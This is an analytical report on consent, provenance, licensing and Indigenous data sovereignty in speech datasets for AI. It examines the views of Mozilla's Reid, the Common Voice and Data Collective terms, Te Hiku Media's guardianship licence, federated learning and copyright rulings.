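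Other projects face the same limit. In its *Terms of Use*, Kyutai promises to try to remove a withdrawn voice from pending releases and internal databases, but this doesn't cover copies that other people hold. Withdrawal is therefore most effective before publication, and a fair consent form would explain this before the speaker starts recording.

### Children's voices and federated learning

Speech software often has trouble with children's voices, partly because developers have few recordings of them. Mycroft's users encountered this problem. In *Building a training data-set of kids voices* (2018), a thread on Mozilla's forum, one reply quoted Common Voice terms that let young people take part with a parent's consent and supervision. Another explained that the project had no formal process for collecting that consent. The Data Collective's terms for data providers now exclude personal data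 about anyone under 18 unless Mozilla approves it in writing.

Reid suggests federated learning for such sensitive recordings. Suppose three hospitals each hold recordings of children in speech therapy. A developer sends each hospital a copy of the same model, and the hospital trains it on its own computers. The hospitals keep the recordings and send back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The developer combines these changes into one model and repeats the process. The developer never receives the recordings, but each local copy of the model does process them, so Reid's description of the data as "never seen by the model" isn't quite right.

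This reduces the number of people who could leak or misuse the recordings, but it doesn't make them completely private. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the changes a participant sends back. Developers can make this harder by adding random noise to the changes, though this usually reduces accuracy.

Federated learning also does not control what people do with the finished model. Reid said the main reason to guard children's speech is to stop people from generating synthetic children's voices for harmful purposes. Her example of a legitimate use was a well-governed project to build a synthetic child's voice. Federated learning would protect the recordings in that project, but anyone who obtained the model could still use it to generate a child's voice. Preventing that would require restrictions on who can use the model.

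Federated learning also makes data harder to check, because developers never receive the recordings and so can't listen to them. The interviewee who found only North American voices in a dataset did so by listening. The hospitals would have to document who the speakers are, and they would still need consent from the children's parents.

### Following data like coffee beans

In the podcast, Reid compared data to the coffee she and her interviewer had drunk that morning. They could ask where the beans, soy milk and water came from and expect reasonably clear answers, but asking the same about the data behind ChatGPT or Claude gets a much vaguer reply. Reid thinks regulators should treat data as a supply chain, with a record of each step from its source to the finished model.

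LibriSpeech shows why provenance records would help. A company that traced its model's data back to LibriVox would at least learn that the speakers had volunteered to read audiobooks. But a provenance record doesn't guarantee consent, since even a complete one could show that every speaker in a dataset had refused.

The comparison is also weaker on verification. Auditors inspect the farms and traders behind Fairtrade coffee. On the Data Collective, the data provider promises that it has obtained every legally required consent. Mozilla may screen datasets but has no duty to, and it disclaims responsibility for verifying that they are legal. People who download a dataset learn what its provider says about consent, which is more than most scraped datasets offer but less than an audit would provide.

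Reid sees signs of progress in AS 42001, the Australian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. She said that a large part of it is about data provenance and dataset supply chains, but the standard is mainly about how an organisation sets policies, assesses risks and assigns responsibility for its AI systems. Of the 38 controls in its annex, five deal with data, and one of those requires a process for recording provenance. Another three cover relationships with suppliers and customers. A company can meet the provenance requirement with internal records that it never shows to speakers.

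Reid also criticized Australian policy, stressing that this was her own view and not Mozilla's. She said the country had planned stronger legislation on data provenance but had ended up with voluntary guardrails, under which no one could be held to account. In September 2024 the government published ten voluntary guardrails, including one on data quality and provenance, and proposed mandatory versions for high-risk uses of AI. In October 2025 it replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six voluntary practices. Its National AI Plan, published that December, relied on existing laws instead of mandatory guardrails.

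When Reid spoke in March 2026, she was right that the government had retreated, although the proposal it dropped had not become a bill. Her point about accountability goes too far, because Australia's Privacy Act still applies to many organisations that collect recordings of identifiable people. However, the Act does not include a general duty to publish where training data came from, and Reid wants legislation to create one.

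### Consent at the scale of Whisper

Many developers would reply that individual consent is unworkable for modern AI. Whisper's original 680,000 hours of training audio would take 77 years to play without a break, and nobody could contact everyone who speaks in it. When Mozilla Foundation launched the Data Collective, Common Voice had gathered just over 30,000 hours from volunteers in about eight years, less than a twentieth of Whisper's total. Hutiri and colleagues found the same pattern across the field, where scraping dominated among datasets of more than 1,000 hours.

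Others doubt that individual consent means much even when people are asked for it. An essay from Mozilla Foundation, which runs the Data Collective, calls informed consent "broken" as a solution and argues that it is meaningless when people have no real agency, cannot opt out and don't have a good sense of how others will use their data. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adds that different people's data is often interlinked and argues for collective decisions. For example, the accent classifiers that worry Reid could sort callers who never donated a recording.

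The best reply to the essay is that most of its complaints are about bad consent processes, and collectors can build better ones. CLEAR Global's *Informed consent* describes the charity's process for its voice data project. Contributors accept the platform's general terms and then a separate form that explains how the project will use their voices, how reviewers will check the recordings, and how to withdraw consent or have data deleted. This gives contributors more choice about machine learning than LibriVox readers had, but it doesn't solve the problem of interlinked data.

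Not every project needs Whisper's scale. In her tutorial, Reid adapted Whisper with recordings from about 700 Australians. For many underserved languages there is little audio online to scrape, so someone has to find and record speakers anyway, and asking what they agree to adds little to the cost. This argument is much weaker for Reid's adapted model, because Whisper had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech from other people, whom the Australians' consent does not cover.

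## Open licences, payment and Indigenous control

After speakers agree to share a recording, someone still has to decide who else may use it and on what terms. Common Voice gives its recordings to everyone. The Mozilla Data Collective lets whoever uploads a dataset choose the conditions and, since July 2026, charge for it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, controls its recordings on behalf of Māori language speakers. Reid supports the first two approaches. She has publicly discussed the third with Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, but the arguments for it come from him and his colleagues.

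### One recording under three sets of rules

Suppose a woman records an hour of stories in an Indigenous language at her community's radio station. A student wants to use the recording for a free dictation app, and a large company wants it for a voice assistant.

If the station releases the recording under CC0, as Common Voice does, both can use it without asking permission, crediting the speaker, paying the station or sharing what they build. In December 2025, Mozilla Data Collective listed a Common Voice dataset in Copainalá Zoque, an Indigenous language of southern Mexico, under CC0. Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025) summarises Mozilla's argument for openness, which is that most developers either scrape data without consent or pay people badly to make it, and that open datasets from volunteers are the remedy.

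The station could instead put the recording on the Data Collective and choose its own terms. Mozilla Common Voice's *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective* (2025) mentions several alternatives to CC0. CC-BY lets anyone use the recording if they give credit. CC-BY-SA also requires anyone who shares an adaptation to do so on the same terms, though lawyers disagree about whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria designed for African datasets, gives users in developing countries freer access and has benefit-sharing terms for others.

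The station could also write a licence under which the student pays nothing and the company pays $1,000. In May 2026, Mozilla Foundation announced an early version of a tool that lets owners review each request before allowing a download. The Data Collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, described the aim in Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) as "fair value exchange" and "a less extractive set of norms".

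Te Hiku regards itself as a guardian of the speech it holds, and would deny that the station owns the recording. It named its licence after kaitiakitanga, the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who wants the data must ask for it and agree to respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and pass benefits back to Māori. Under similar rules, the student would probably get the recording if the app served the community, but the company might be refused however much it offered to pay.

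Mozilla and Te Hiku disagree about who gains most from open data. Mozilla is thinking of people like the student, who could never afford to collect recordings. Te Hiku argues that well-funded outsiders are best placed to exploit open data, because colonisation left many Indigenous people without the means to do so. Te Hiku therefore builds its own technology. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for Te Hiku in ten days, and it used the recordings to train a speech recogniser.

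CC0 is also complicated by the 2025 user terms of Mozilla Data Collective, now the only official source of Common Voice, which apply in addition to each dataset's licence. One clause lets people host a copy elsewhere if the licence expressly permits it, but an appendix forbids redistribution without mentioning that exception. A developer who downloads a CC0 dataset may therefore have agreed not to redistribute it, even though CC0 allows redistribution. Any such restriction comes from accepting the platform's terms, which someone who gets a copy from a friend has not done.

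A colleague of Reid's presented the Open Source Initiative webinar *Beyond Extraction*, which credits her research. In it, the Data Collective said that Common Voice "continues unchanged". That is true of its copyright status, but people now get the data differently.

### Why Reid supports both free and paid data

In the State Library Victoria podcast, Reid called it "absolutely fair and reasonable" for an organisation to give data away if that is its mission. She thinks organisations that produce data in the course of their business should be able to earn from it. Her example was media companies, which were losing visitors to search engines while AI developers scraped their articles without paying.

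These positions are consistent if Reid's principle is that whoever creates data should choose what happens to it. But several people may have helped create a dataset, and only some of them get a choice. A Common Voice volunteer can't ask for payment or exclude a particular company, because the project had already chosen CC0. On the Data Collective, the uploader chooses, and the uploader could be a business that paid its speakers by the hour.

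Reid's own research is a good argument for open data, since her Whisper tests relied on free access to Common Voice. An auditor who had to negotiate with a dozen data owners might give up, and an owner that sold data to the company being audited would have a reason to refuse access.

### Trove, Common Crawl and the cost of scraping

Reid's main complaint about scraping is that AI companies profit from work they didn't pay for. Her example is Trove, the National Library of Australia's online collection of newspapers, photographs and other records. Library staff digitised and catalogued the material, and volunteers have corrected hundreds of millions of lines of scanned newspaper text. In her lecture, Reid said developers had scraped Trove to build AI models and none of the benefits had gone back to the people who did the work. She didn't say how much of any model's training data came from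 Trove, and outsiders can't easily find out if companies keep that data secret.

The complaint is in tension with her support for Common Voice. Common Voice's CC0 licence permits the kind of unpaid use she objects to in Trove's case, and by her own account Trove also released its data under a Creative Commons licence. The best defence is that the volunteers had different purposes. People who record sentences for Common Voice know they are helping to build speech technology, whereas those who corrected old newspaper text in Trove were helping other readers.

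Reid said she could see both sides of Common Crawl, a non-profit project that copies a large part of the web and lets anyone use the result, including developers who can't afford to run their own scrapers. Some people regard it as public infrastructure and an alternative to depending on commercial models, but the people whose pages it copies get nothing. Many sites now block its scraper, which changes what the collection contains. This could hurt small developers most, since a large company can pay a publisher for the missing articles.

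Scraping also takes up library staff time. Reid said so many bots now visit online collections that people spend their days trying to keep them out. This problem doesn't depend on who owns the material, and a library would have it even if everything on its site were out of copyright. Offering the whole collection as one download, free or paid, might reduce the traffic, but only from scrapers willing to use it.

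### What copyright law allows

Reid told her audience that wholesale scraping is "not technically illegal" under copyright, because the law hasn't kept up with technology. In the podcast she made the same claim about a large company she didn't name, which bought books, scanned them for training and threw them away.

American law partly supports her. Courts decide case by case whether copying counts as "fair use", which needs no permission. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train its models on them, but that fair use didn't cover the millions of pirated books it had kept. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. A few months before that ruling, another judge rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing search tool.

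Australian law is stricter than Reid suggested. It has no general fair use exception, and in October 2025 the government ruled out a new exception for text and data mining. A company that copied protected works in Australia to train a model would usually need permission. This may not help Australian copyright owners much, because the largest AI companies do most of their training overseas.

Stronger copyright wouldn't necessarily help Trove either. Much of its newspaper text dates from before 1955 and is out of copyright, so the library has nothing to license there. It could still charge for a convenient, well-organised copy.

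### "Techno colonisation" and the CARE principles

In the 2025 interview with the ANU School of Cybernetics, Reid compared the arrival of OpenAI, Anthropic and other foreign AI companies to the British colonisation of Australia, which destroyed Indigenous languages and cultures. She said she used the term "techno colonisation" because these companies bring in technology that doesn't necessarily work in an Australian context. As an example, she said in her lecture that for a long time Whisper transcribed "Eora nation", a name for Aboriginal people of the Sydney area, as "urination".

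That error is offensive, but an Australian company could have made it too. Jones's argument is about who takes the language and who profits from it, which is closer to what people usually mean by colonisation. He made it in Reid's *In Conversation* (2024), a public discussion with Reid and Keir Winesmith at the National Film and Sound Archive in Canberra. According to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cybernetics helps create Fantastic Futures* (2024), he said the language beaten out of Māori ancestors "is now being stolen from our mouths and sold back to us". This report relies on the school's account for the quotation because the archive's own page, NFSA's *Fantastic Futures Conference, Canberra 2024*, doesn't list the session.

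Jones's colleague Keoni Mahelona, whom Mozilla's *Lend Me Your Voice* introduces as a leader of Indigenous data rights, had made a similar criticism in a 2023 essay with others at Te Hiku. They called Whisper a case study in colonisation because OpenAI had trained it on Māori speech without asking Māori.

At the 2024 event, Reid urged cultural institutions to agree on policies before technology companies approached them for data. She also asked what an Australian-made Whisper might look like. Such a model could reduce dependence on foreign companies. But an agency in Canberra could also take Aboriginal recordings without permission, so national control alone wouldn't satisfy Jones.

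Reid adds that time is short, with more than 100 of Australia's languages down to their last speakers. When a language disappears, she says, its people's knowledge and heritage go with it. A 2020 national report broadly supports her figure, counting 123 Indigenous languages in use and only 12 that it considered relatively strong. She also says the world loses an Indigenous language every fortnight, a common estimate that is probably too high. The Catalogue of Endangered Languages, a research project, put the rate for all languages at about one every three months.

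Urgency is a reason to record elderly speakers soon, if they want that, but not to publish the recordings soon. A community can keep a recording private for years while it decides who may hear it and whether anyone may train software on it.

The CARE principles offer a standard for such decisions. Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues set them out in a 2020 paper in the *Data Science Journal*, as a complement to the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. A dataset can meet all of the FAIR principles even if the people it describes gain nothing and had no chance to refuse. CARE has four parts:

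- Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, for example through better services or new local businesses.
- Authority to control means that they have the right to govern the data, including how it represents them.
- Responsibility means that people who work with the data should show how their work supports Indigenous self-determination, and help communities build the skills to use data themselves.
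- Ethics means that Indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including in later uses.

Reid said that current methods of collecting AI data "bulldoze" these principles. CC0 is also hard to reconcile with the second, because a community could use its authority to choose CC0, but its children couldn't reverse that decision. Payment helps with collective benefit but doesn't give a community the power to refuse.

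### Owning a dataset and having authority over it

Lewis-Jong said, when announcing the access-request tool, that giving communities control over access, governance and returns is "what meaningful data sovereignty looks like in practice". Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, languages, lands and cultures. The Data Collective's terms give control to the data provider, which may not be the Indigenous people concerned.

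Mozilla Data Collective takes providers' word that they have the necessary rights, as it does with consent. Copyright in an old field recording usually belongs to the researcher or institution that made it. A museum could therefore truthfully say that it owned a recording of an Aboriginal elder, and sell access without asking the elder's descendants. The terms require providers to have collected data ethically and treated participants fairly, but that is not the same as requiring a community's permission.

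A community that uploads its own recordings also grants Mozilla an exclusive licence to host the dataset, unless it opts out when it uploads. Read literally, this could stop the radio station from offering the same file on its own website. The community must also enforce its own licence for the dataset. Mozilla may monitor how people use the dataset, but it has no duty to.

A community with an established way of making decisions could still use the platform well by uploading the recordings itself and approving each request. But the software can't determine who speaks for the community. The storyteller's family might want her recording to circulate when the elders do not. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, or tribes, so it can turn to existing institutions, though even Te Hiku doesn't speak for all Māori. Its approach also takes engineers, computers and money, which many smaller language communities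 don't have.

This problem is harder for libraries. Reid said that Indigenous protocols can differ between parts of the same country, so one set of rules won't work for a national collection. Sometimes colonisation has left no family or cultural presence to consult. At the 2024 conference, Kirsten Thorpe of the University of Technology Sydney asked what free, prior and informed consent can mean for historical collections, when the people in them had no chance to give or refuse it.

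Reid described this as a major challenge and didn't claim to have solved it. Keeping a tape closed prevents misuse, but it could also hide the tape from descendants who don't know it exists. A library could list the tape publicly, let people ask to hear it and forbid AI training until someone with a claim to it comes forward. Selling access in the meantime would be hard to justify under CARE, because the library would earn money from the tape without being able to ask the people with a claim to it.

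### Whether a market would restrain AI companies

After Reid's lecture, an audience member asked whether she was using the master's tools. The phrase comes from the writer Audre Lorde, who argued that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. The questioner worried that systems like the Data Collective would leave AI companies in control of other people's labour and information.

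Reid answered "partially yes and partially no". She said small developers can hardly build large models, because such models need huge amounts of data and the only ready-made source is Common Crawl, which many sites have left. She wants to give these developers different tools and teach them how to use them. She also said the platform would force big companies to pay for data they now scrape. She admitted the new system might not work, but thought it was worth trying.

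"Force" is too strong, because a company that can scrape the data it needs has no reason to buy it. The Data Collective replies that free data is running out. In its webinar, it estimated that the public web contains 60 to 160 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that GPT-5 needed 114 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published the GPT-5 figure, so the comparison is rough. A shortage of text would also do little to help the radio station unless companies wanted speech in its language.

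Payments arrived later than Reid expected. In March 2026 she said they would start within a month or two, but in May Mozilla Foundation still called them "upcoming". They opened to verified organisations on 30 July, according to Pangeanic (2026), a language data company that signed up as a provider. Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* gives the same date. The seller keeps the whole fee and the buyer pays 5 percent on top, so the station's $1,000 licence would cost the company $1,050. Pangeanic was still preparing its first listings at the launch. It is too early to know what communities will earn.

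The library agreements are less advanced. In March, Reid said the Data Collective was in talks with two major institutions in the United States and a national one in Australia, but had signed nothing. Pangeanic's list of early providers includes no library, archive or museum, and no agreement with any of the three institutions appears to have become public since.

Paid data could shut out the small developers whom Reid wants to help, as commercial suppliers' prices already do. She expects owners to charge more for datasets that are large, high-quality or niche, and recordings in underserved languages are almost always niche. Common Voice is still free, and owners who charge for data can give students and local developers free access, but no rule requires them to.

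Licences also can't stop people who ignore them. In Entrepreneur UK's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, an interviewee from the Data Collective said that technical checks, contracts and user reports don't eliminate the risk of bad actors, but that this was a reason to keep building better tools. That is a fair reply about copying, because a file behind an approval step is harder to take than one on a public web page. Detection is the bigger problem, because if a buyer passed the recording to another company, the station might never hear about it. If it did, it might have to sue in a foreign court over a $1,000 licence.

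The market could also end up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, since they have the most money to spend. Reid said the Data Collective was talking to "a lot of big players", and Mozilla Foundation counts "AI Unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion, among its users. A defender could say these companies will get data somehow, so it is better if they pay for it. Payment would address Reid's complaint about unpaid work but not Jones's about selling a language back to its speakers. The company could pay the station once and then charge its listeners every month for a voice assistant in their own language. The station could use its licence to demand a share of the revenue or free access for speakers, but it would need enough bargaining power to make the company accept.
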